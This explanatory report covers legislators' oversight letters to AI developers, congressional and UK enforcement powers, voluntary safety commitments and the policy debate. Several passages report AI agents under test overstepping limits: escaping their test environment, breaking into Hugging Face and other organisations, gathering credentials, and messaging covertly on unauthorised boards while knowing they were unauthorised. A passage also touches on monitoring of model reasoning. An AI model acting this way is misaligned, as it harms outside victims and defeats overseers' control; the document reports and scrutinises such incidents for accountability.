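# Legislators' letters demanding answers from AI developers over safety lapses

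## Who can write to an AI developer, and who can make it answer

On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the US House of Representatives, and 21 colleagues wrote to the AI developer Anthropic to ask how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They wanted an answer by 24 August, and Anthropic replied that day. On 2 September, Casar complained in a second letter that the reply had not addressed the question (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

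Members of the US Congress were already sending AI companies questions with a deadline in 2023. Since 2024, they and members of the UK Parliament have written repeatedly about safety lapses. Most of these later letters went to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The best-known British one went to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. At first the letters were mostly about promises, such as whether a company had given safety research the computing power it had pledged. In 2026 the subject became AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that agents under test had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

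In an oversight letter, legislators ask a company or agency for information, usually with numbered questions and a deadline. The sender sets the number of questions and the deadline. In July 2024 five senators gave OpenAI 22 days to answer 12 questions, in a letter on file with Senator Schatz's office (2024). Casar's letter to OpenAI, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) released alongside the one to Anthropic, asked 23 questions, many with several parts, and allowed 14 days. OpenAI took 21 days to reply, according to the follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). The delay had no legal consequence because the deadline in such a letter is only a request.

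Some senders ask developers to act rather than answer questions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August 2026 urging them to halt the development of advanced AI, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026). A month later, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

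### From a letter to a contempt charge

Congress lends its powers of compulsion to its committees, so the force of an American letter depends on whether the person who signed it can call on a committee. According to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, any member may investigate on their own initiative, but without the support of the chamber or a committee they generally cannot issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) or use other compulsory powers.

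Casar's letters belong on this bottom rung. He sits on the House Oversight Committee, but he is a Democrat in a House with a Republican majority, and none of his co-signers chaired a committee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, signed simply as a senator when he put seven questions to OpenAI on 9 September 2026 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Although the five senators who wrote in July 2024 sat with the Democrats, who then controlled the Senate, they wrote as individuals and had no more power to compel an answer than Casar did.

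A letter from a committee or subcommittee chair is also a request. The company may decline it, but the chair can then take further action. On 31 July 2026 Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party), wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), asked for a briefing but had no numbered questions or deadline. The request was far milder than Casar's 23 questions, but The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* described it in August as the only formal request with a committee behind it. Another came from the Senate in September, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management. He sent 16 questions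 and a wide demand for documents, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

A briefing is a meeting, usually behind closed doors, at which company staff take questions from members or their aides. No rule obliges a company to give one, and the public may never learn what was said. A hearing is usually public, and the chair picks the subject and date and, in many committees, decides whether witnesses take an oath. Under House rules, a majority of the minority members can demand witnesses of their own choosing once a hearing is called, but they cannot call one themselves. This is why Casar sent a third letter on 10 August to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, as his office announced in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

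A subpoena is the first step that creates a legal duty to respond. Committees prefer to do without one, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies and agencies meet many voluntary requests in part or in full. It also quotes the Supreme Court's 1927 remark that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing". Even a willing company may want a subpoena if a confidentiality duty prevents it from answering, and a committee can issue a "friendly subpoena" to give it legal cover.

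The House and Senate have different rules on who can issue a subpoena. In the House, nearly every committee lets its chair issue one alone, usually after telling or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, chairs need the ranking member's consent everywhere except at the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A minority senator can therefore often block a subpoena but can never issue one. Hawley's subcommittee is part of the Homeland Security committee, but the exception does not cover it, so he would probably need the support of either his own ranking member or the full committee's chair.

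Minority members have some other tools, but none applies directly to companies. Senators can delay legislation to bargain with other senators and the administration. A statute lets any five members of the Senate Homeland Security committee, or seven of the House Oversight Committee, request information from executive agencies, which might include what a developer had told the government. Since 2023, however, the House has required the Oversight chair to be one of the seven, so the minority there can do little with the statute on its own. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce these requests.

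If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can pursue it for contempt. The company generally cannot ask a court to cancel the subpoena in advance, so it has to refuse and then defend the refusal. In a criminal case, the committee reports the refusal to its chamber, which in practice votes before referring the matter to a federal prosecutor. Wilful refusal carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the documents. A civil suit is a better way to get them, because a judge can order the company to comply. The Senate has a statute for such suits and has authorised them only against people outside the executive branch, including the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company. The House has no such statute and relies on less settled case law. Each chamber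 can also, in theory, have its own officer arrest a witness, but neither seems to have done so since the 1930s.

Most of the Congressional Research Service's doubts about enforcement concern officials who refuse on a president's instructions. An AI company has no such protection. If a chair issued a subpoena to OpenAI and the chamber backed it, OpenAI would be in a weak position to resist for long. The obstacle is finding a chair who wants to issue one.

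### When a false answer is a crime

Whether lying in a reply is an offence also depends on whether the letter comes from a committee or a lone member. Federal law punishes knowingly false statements to the government, but in 1995 the Supreme Court overturned the long-standing reading that this law covered statements to Congress and the courts, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. The *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* restored the coverage, but only in part for Congress. Apart from administrative business such as payment claims, the offence now covers only statements in an investigation or review conducted under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress" and according to the chamber's rules. Even a speaker who is not under oath can face a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

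A deliberate lie in answer to Hawley's questions would therefore very likely be a crime. So would a lie in a briefing to Ogles and Ramirez, since the Congressional Research Service reads the offence as covering interviews with committee staff. A lie to Casar, Blumenthal or the five senators of 2024 probably would not be a crime. A prosecutor could argue that a member's own office is an "office of the Congress", but the phrase appears alongside "committee" and "commission", so it more naturally means an institution like the Congressional Budget Office.

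Perjury requires an oath, a material falsehood and a quorum present when the falsehood is told. A quorum is normally two members in a House committee and can be as few as one in the Senate. A separate offence covers anyone who corruptly obstructs a committee's inquiry, including by hiding or altering documents. Congress can only refer such cases to the Justice Department. These laws do little about the most common fault in companies' replies to letters, which is skipping questions, because a developer that ignores a question from a minority member has neither lied nor disobeyed an order.

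### The British equivalents

An open letter from MPs and peers (members of the unelected House of Lords) has no formal status in parliamentary procedure, and anyone can organise one. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the letter that 60 MPs and peers sent to Google DeepMind in August 2025. The company is not obliged to reply.

MPs and peers can also put written questions to ministers, who by convention answer within days in the Commons and about two weeks in the Lords. The answers go on the public record. A question must concern something for which the minister is responsible, so a member can ask what the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has examined, but cannot use a written question to ask Google DeepMind anything. Ministers may also refuse to answer on grounds of cost or commercial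 confidentiality, and they could easily cite confidentiality where AISI has tested a model by agreement with its developer.

Select committees, which examine a subject or a government department, have the Commons' authority to send for "persons, papers and records". They normally invite witnesses, and summon them only when an invitation fails. In November 2018 the committee then responsible for digital policy used this power to obtain internal Facebook documents from a software executive who was visiting London. Mark Zuckerberg, who was in California, declined its invitations and never appeared. Committees cannot enforce a summons abroad, which matters less for Google DeepMind, with its headquarters in London, than for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives work in San Francisco.

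Parliament has weaker means of enforcement than Congress. A committee can report a refusal to the House, and the House can declare a contempt, as it did in 2019 when the political strategist Dominic Cummings would not appear, but it only admonished him. The Commons last fined someone in 1666, and its power to imprison has fallen out of use. In 2021 its Committee of Privileges proposed making refusal a criminal offence. Misleading a committee is also a contempt, but it is perjury only if the witness has sworn an oath, and committees seldom ask for one. Unlike in Congress, an opposition MP may chair a committee, because the parties share out the chairs. The committee as a whole still decides what to demand, though, and the governing party usually has a majority on it.

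### The promises behind the letters

Several letters rely on voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires a company to keep. President Biden's administration announced the first set, the White House commitments, on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included testing models internally and with outsiders before release, guarding unreleased models against theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. They covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 asked it to document how it planned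 to keep its commitments.

Public reporting of this kind is mostly done through model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In December 2025 four senators from both parties (named on Senator Britt's website) wrote to AI companies about these documents, calling them "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" (quoted in Alabama Political Reporter, 2025).

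The second set is the Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Others joined later. Each promised to publish its own safety framework and, with some exceptions, to be open about how it applied that framework. The British letter of 2025 relied on Google's signature.

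Neither text has an enforcement clause, so no body checks compliance, there is no penalty, and nobody has a right to complain. Breaking such a promise may still be risky if customers relied on it, because US consumer protection law forbids deception. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the regulator that enforces that law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for their marketing materials and for documents on their security incidents and safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

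### The principal letters

The table lists the main letters since July 2024. It includes the April 2026 letter from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, because he asked Anthropic about changes to its safety policies as well as a leak of its source code, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). "None known" means that neither side is known to have published a reply.

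| Date | Senders | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Public reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | Senators Schatz, Luján, Welch, Warner and King | OpenAI | Press reports on safety and employment practices | 13 August 2024 | Yes |
| 1 August 2024 | Senator Grassley | OpenAI | Limits on staff speaking to regulators | 15 August 2024 | None known |
| 8 August 2024 | Senator Warren and Rep. Trahan | OpenAI | Treatment of whistleblowers; safety reviews | 22 August 2024 | None known |
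| 29 August 2025 | 60 MPs and peers | Google DeepMind | Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full safety report | None | Press statement |
| 26 November 2025 | Rep. Garbarino, chair of House Homeland Security, and two subcommittee chairs | Anthropic | Use of Claude by Chinese state-linked hackers | Hearing on 17 December 2025 | Yes, as testimony |
| 2 April 2026 | Rep. Gottheimer | Anthropic | Source code leak; changed safety policies | None reported | None known |
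| 31 July 2026 | Reps. Ogles (chair) and Ramirez (ranking member) | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident | None | None known |
| 10 August 2026 | Rep. Casar and 28 others | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident | 24 August 2026 | Yes, 31 August |
| 10 August 2026 | Rep. Casar and 21 others | Anthropic | Three break-ins during tests | 24 August 2026 | Yes, 24 August |
| 10 August 2026 | Senator Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Break-ins by the companies' models | None reported | None known |
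| 2 September 2026 | Rep. Casar | OpenAI, Anthropic (separate letters) | Replies he judged insufficient | 15 September 2026 | None known |
| 9 September 2026 | Senator Blumenthal | OpenAI | Agents' covert use of public websites; limits on the outside audit | 24 September 2026 | None known |
| 9 September 2026 | Senator Hawley (subcommittee chair) | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident; redactions in OpenAI's report | 1 October 2026 | Press statement |
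| 10 September 2026 | Senator Van Hollen | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident | Immediate | Press statement |

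## Four views of what these letters can achieve

Few of the people who signed these letters could have forced a company to reply, and the companies knew it. People disagree about whether the letters are still worth sending. The legislators who write them believe a public question can influence a company even without a subpoena. The developers say they already account for themselves through their own reports and outside reviewers. Many campaigners want binding laws, while the Republican leaders in Washington want to leave the companies largely alone. These groups overlap, since several letter writers sponsor bills and OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules.

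### The legislators who write

Legislators usually start from something the company has already promised. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Sen. Schatz (2024), Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four other senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its pledge to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and whether it followed the whistleblower rules it imposed on its suppliers. Public trust in OpenAI, they wrote, depended partly on "its fidelity to its public promises and mission". On this reasoning, a company that wins trust with a public promise owes the public an answer about whether it has kept it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed the 2025 letter to Google DeepMind on similar grounds. He warned that if leading companies treat their commitments as optional, they may race to release increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards.

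The five senators also made a national security argument. OpenAI was working with defence and security agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, so the government had a direct interest in whether the company's own systems were secure. This argument is limited, because an agency that works with OpenAI can write disclosure duties into the contract, and Congress can then question the agency. Members in the minority have little power to get answers from agencies either, so writing to the company may still be their quickest way to get them.

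By 2026 legislators had a stronger claim to answers, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations. In their letter, Rep. Casar and his colleagues raised possible negligence by OpenAI and a possible threat to national security, and concluded that "Congress and the American people need to know what occurred". In his letter, Senator Blumenthal pointed out that the break-ins could count as a federal crime. He also noted that OpenAI had described its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and cited safety researchers who feared that this would make the next incident harder to investigate.

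Legislators also need facts to decide whether to legislate. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, told OpenAI in August 2024 that they were asking about its whistleblower protections to learn "whether federal intervention may be necessary" (Office of Sen. Warren, 2024). On this view, even an evasive reply is useful because it gives members a reason to propose a law.

A written reply also puts a company on record, so others can later check what it said. Warren and Trahan reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had told the Senate in 2023 it was "vital" for AI companies to test their models, internally and externally, before release. Casar treated the 2026 replies in the same way. In a follow-up letter, he quoted a footnote in which OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complained that the company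 had neither described nor counted them. Because OpenAI had reported that some of its staff noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission, Casar also pressed Anthropic again on whether anyone there, or at its testing contractor Irregular, had seen anything odd before 23 July.

The letters are limited because a legislator cannot easily tell whether an answer is complete. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, saw employees as part of the remedy. He feared that OpenAI's employment contracts might be stopping staff from reporting problems to regulators, and he asked for the revised wording so that Congress could conduct "objective and independent oversight" (Grassley (2024)). A company takes a risk in giving a misleading answer if its staff are free to contradict it. Two years later, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI had fired safety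 researchers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin (2026)). They also asked him to keep OpenAI's pause on model development in place until independent oversight existed.

### The developers

OpenAI and Anthropic accept that they owe the public an account of what their models did, and argue that they have given one. When Hawley and Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI in September 2026, its spokesperson Nate Evans answered that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News. OpenAI had similarly referred Casar to its blog post, a conference presentation and reports by outside groups. In 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had assured the five senators that OpenAI applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", NDTV reported. Google DeepMind defended Gemini 2.5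 Pro in 2025 by saying that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

The best argument for this position is how much the companies have admitted. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July had not understood what the board meant. OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards to the tests, or run its software for monitoring models' reasoning on them. It wrote that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also published extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages, including some in which agents recognised that they were probably doing something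 unauthorised and carried on.

Anthropic was similarly frank in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reported that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is really thinking. It also admitted that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks. Few legislators would have known enough to ask about either problem. Internal investigations have an advantage over letters because they can find problems that no outsider would think to raise.

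The companies also point to outside reviewers. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident, and it let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study risks from AI, investigate how the models had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026), METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Anthropic has arranged a METR review too. While collecting transcripts for it in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search of about 141,000 had missed, and in them a fourth break-in, from January 2026. A developer could fairly cite this as evidence that outside review works, but it is also evidence that Anthropic's first account,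 given in good faith as far as anyone knows, was incomplete.

Legislators object mainly that the companies choose the reviewers and set the terms. Casar dismissed the METR and Redwood work as supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" and complained that they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal, citing *The New York Times*, put the limit at a single week of data. Either way, the reviewers could not examine the message boards of May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Reviewers also rely on help from the company's staff. Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the investigation, is one of the safety researchers OpenAI later fired. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that fear and unclear rules among staff would "weaken third-party accountability".

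Casar asked both companies to publish their logs, the recorded actions and outputs of the agents, and neither did. Neither OpenAI's August account nor Anthropic's gives a reason for withholding them, and Casar did not mention one when he went through the companies' replies point by point. The likely reasons are therefore inferences, though reasonable ones.

The most obvious reason not to release the complete logs is security. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely used tool for storing software packages, and in Hugging Face's systems, so complete logs would amount to instructions for repeating the attack. The logs must also contain other people's secrets, because the agents collected passwords and other credentials, obtained some private data and used accounts on four outside services. In the messages it published, OpenAI replaced the name of a dataset's owner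 with a general description, which suggests it had this concern in mind. Finally, the logs could reveal trade secrets. Competitors can learn a lot about how a company trains and tests its models from the models' raw reasoning, and may even be able to train their own models on it.

These are good reasons for redacting the logs or delaying their release, but much weaker reasons for refusing to show them to anyone in government. Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access, not to publish the logs, and a committee can take sensitive documents in confidence. The concern for third parties is also less persuasive when the main victim wants the material released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces within a week of its disclosure, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong,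 2026).

### Campaigners for binding law

Many campaigners object that a company can decide how much of an oversight letter to answer. Ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations wrote to Congress. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that OpenAI designed the test, set the agents' goals and controlled the safeguards, while outsiders bore the risk. It calls for "safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill", and argues that voluntary schemes cannot make a company take part, hold every company to the same standard, guarantee an independent evaluation or impose consequences when something goes wrong.

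Much of this applies to letters as well. A company may ignore one, and each legislator asks different questions, so the public cannot easily compare developers' answers. Public Citizen and its allies still wanted Congress to keep asking, while also investigating and considering stronger statutory safeguards. Public Citizen's *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation* went further after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents involving its models.

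The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for safety legislation, had taken a similar position when the five senators wrote to OpenAI in 2024. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought it appropriate for senators to seek information without a federal law in place, but "not enough", because companies had not always kept their voluntary commitments. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reported a similar reaction to Hawley's investigation, that it was an important step but "only a start".

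Some insiders share the campaigners' distrust of self-regulation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the company would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most work (Saunders, 2024). He wanted developers to share test results and supported Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which included an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency.

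A harsher version of this criticism is that letters do harm because they pass for oversight. On this view, members get a headline, the company gets credit for replying, and the pressure for a law fades. Neither Public Citizen nor Green-Lowe makes this claim. PauseAI plainly sees some value in letters, since it organised the British one, but no letter can order the halt it wants.

Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions and got what The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) called "a partial answer". In the EU, by contrast, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to a regulator, the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model.

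Two gaps weaken the case for law in this comparison. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research and never on the market, so the duty to report may not apply. The AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers, so nobody outside can tell whether it has acted. Casar's questions may have had no force, but anyone can read them and see what OpenAI left out. To do better on both counts, a law would have to cover models that a company keeps to itself and require some publication.

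Many letter writers want such laws themselves. Casar called for "federal guardrails" in the same letter as his questions, and told the Speaker that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI, according to The Next Web. Blumenthal used his letter to promote his bill on mandatory independent auditing. These members see letters as something they can do while they lack the votes to pass legislation.

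OpenAI also says it wants regulation. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" on the day news broke of Hawley's investigation, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The company said this should include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting rules. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to control the pace of development.

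Campaigners distrust these appeals. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a joint warning about AI, Public Citizen responded with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, accusing the industry of fighting to weaken or block safeguards. The dispute is partly about what a law should require. In June 2026 Altman advised Congress to fund testing of AI models but not to require approval before their release. Lehane's list does not contradict that advice, since a company can support compulsory tests and reports while opposing a regulator with the power to block a release.

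### Supporters of a light touch

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said after meeting Altman in June 2026 that he wanted a "light touch" framework to prevent some of the harms that AI could cause. President Trump has taken a similar position but puts more emphasis on China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

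Johnson and Trump were talking about regulation in general, so applying their view to oversight letters takes some inference. The argument would be that American companies are racing Chinese ones, and every new obligation takes engineers and computing power away from that race. OpenAI has said that its security work after the Hugging Face incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", even though it chose the measures itself. A regulator with less technical knowledge might impose more expense and delay for less benefit, and Chinese developers would not have to bear them.

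Supporters of this view can also argue that cooperation has worked. OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face break-in the day after its investigators made the connection, and it reported the flaws in Artifactory to the software's maker. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood would assess the models' behaviour and that the results would inform a technical report. Ogles and Ramirez asked for their briefing after that announcement, and Casar wrote on 10 August. Anthropic reviewed its own tests without being ordered to and published what it found. A company that expects a subpoena or a fine for every admission might have its lawyers write the next report, and the public would learn less.

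The companies' record of disclosure is less impressive on closer inspection. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet for long. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. By then its earliest known break-in, which dated from January and was found later, had gone unnoticed for about six months. The companies were open about incidents once they knew of them, but cooperation did little to help them find out sooner. The Next Web concluded that the companies keep the initiative because they disclose first, which leaves Congress asking about facts it learned from their blog posts.

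The argument about China also applies more to regulation than to letters. Even a letter with 23 questions occupies some of a company's legal and security staff for a few weeks, but it does not delay a model. The light-touch camp has more reason to worry about what a letter might lead to, such as hearings, a subpoena or a new law, and its members hold the posts that let them prevent all of these. Under the light-touch approach, Congress has so far passed almost no law on AI safety. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, and Congress has done little with the recommendation, according to ABC News.

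Republicans do not all agree with their leaders. Hawley has accused OpenAI of being "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, and of redacting many important details from its report. Ogles was milder, writing with Ramirez that "safety, security, and innovation must coexist", according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. This is closer to the light-touch position, but it fits less well with the idea that the country must give up one to have the others.

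### Five questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept to stay ahead of China, and no letter or reply can settle it. Much of the rest depends on what the companies and legislators did. Five questions matter most.

1. Did the companies keep their promises? Letter writers and campaigners both assume that some promises were broken, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said that they kept theirs. The clearest cases are OpenAI's assurances to senators in 2024 and Google's signature of the Seoul commitments. If the companies mostly kept their word, there is less need for a law to enforce it.

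2. Can staff tell legislators about safety lapses? Grassley's approach depends on employees who can safely contradict their employer. So does the developers' reliance on outside reviewers, who need staff to explain what they are looking at.

3. Did the companies answer the questions? Casar judged both 2026 replies insufficient, and OpenAI points to hundreds of published details. A fair test has to go through the questions one at a time, because a long reply may still miss the main point and a short one may deal with it.

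4. Does compulsion get more than a request? Campaigners believe that legal force would produce what letters have not. The light-touch camp believes that companies volunteer most of what matters. Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission and the few inquiries with a committee behind them provide the first evidence, although investigators may keep what they learn confidential.

5. Did the companies change their conduct because of the letters? This is the hardest to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their testing in the summer of 2026, but they also had the break-ins themselves, the press, their own employees and worried customers to think about. A letter deserves credit only if the company did something that it had not already announced, and preferably something that the legislators had asked for.

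## Whether OpenAI kept the assurances it gave senators in 2024

In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI about particular promises and the company answered in writing, which makes the exchange a good test of whether AI companies keep their promises. OpenAI said it was close to an agreement to let the government test its next model, and it signed one within a month. It also said it was honouring a pledge of computing power for safety research, but it has never published the figures that would show this.

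### A week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new ChatGPT model, on 13 May 2024. Two months later The Washington Post reported (in a story republished by the Sun Journal) that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, into a single week. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its new procedure for these tests. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. Three people told the Post that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

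OpenAI did not dispute that the testing was done in a week. A representative of its preparedness team told the Post that the time was "squeezed" but sufficient. The team had done dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April the representative had also agreed a plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and said it had tested the model internally and externally to comply with the White House commitments. Held also promised more time for testing in future.

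The dispute is about whether a week was enough, and the White House commitments do not settle it. The companies promised to test their models before release but did not say for how long, so even a hurried test counts. The fallback plan is in OpenAI's favour because it would have let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. Many of the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass anyway, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated the tests as an afterthought. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the scores and advises the company's leaders, also had limited time to study the results.

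OpenAI was slower to meet another commitment, to report publicly on what its models can do. At launch it disclosed only that GPT-4o scored no higher than "medium" in any risk category, the highest score at which the framework allowed a release. It published the model's system card, its term for a model card, in August, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). By then people had been using GPT-4o for about three months. The White House commitments set no deadline for such reports, so OpenAI could say it had complied, but the card came too late to help anyone judge the launch.

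### The senators' questions and Kwon's reply

Ten days after the Post's story, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent OpenAI their 12 questions. Four were about employees' freedom to raise concerns, and one was about protecting models and research from theft. The other seven covered computing power, testing by outsiders and by the government, monitoring after release, and the White House commitments. According to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024), OpenAI posted several statements on X in the following days about its safety committee, its testing framework and its employment contracts, possibly in response.

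Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July, 13 days before the deadline, in a letter of at least six pages. News coverage and the passages that Warren and Trahan cited when they wrote to OpenAI a week later show how he addressed compute, outside experts and government access. Neither source covers any answers he gave on monitoring, impact assessments or the White House commitments, so the ratings for those three rest on OpenAI's February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, though Kwon may have told the senators more.

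| Question | What OpenAI provided | Basis | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its 20 percent compute pledge, and how? | A yes, with no known figure | Kwon's letter | Partly answered |
| 7. Can independent experts test systems before release? | More than 100 outside experts had assessed GPT-4o's risks | Kwon's letter | Answered |
| 8. Will independent experts have a role in future testing and in governance? | A new safety committee, reviewing the company's processes | Kwon's letter | Partly answered |
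| 9. Will OpenAI commit its next model to government testing? | Talks on early access were under way | Kwon's letter | Partly answered |
| 10. How does OpenAI monitor models after release, and what has it found? | Reports on misuse, but no estimate of what monitoring misses | 2025 update | Partly answered |
| 11. Will it publish retrospective impact assessments? | No mention of any | 2025 update | Not answered |
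| 12. How will it meet the White House commitments? | An account of similar promises made at other events | 2025 update | Partly answered |

Kwon's most direct answer was about outside experts. He told the senators that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 of them about GPT-4o, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). That number shows that OpenAI consults outsiders, but not how many of them worked on the model before 13 May, how long they had, or whether anything they found could have delayed the launch. His answer on governance was weaker because the senators had asked about independent experts, and he cited the Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of OpenAI's own board.

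The senators asked how widespread a misuse would have to become before OpenAI's monitoring was highly likely to detect it. The answer would let outsiders judge how much it means when OpenAI reports finding no misuse. In its 2025 update, OpenAI pointed to its reports on state-linked hackers and covert influence campaigns, which are useful but describe only the misuse it caught.

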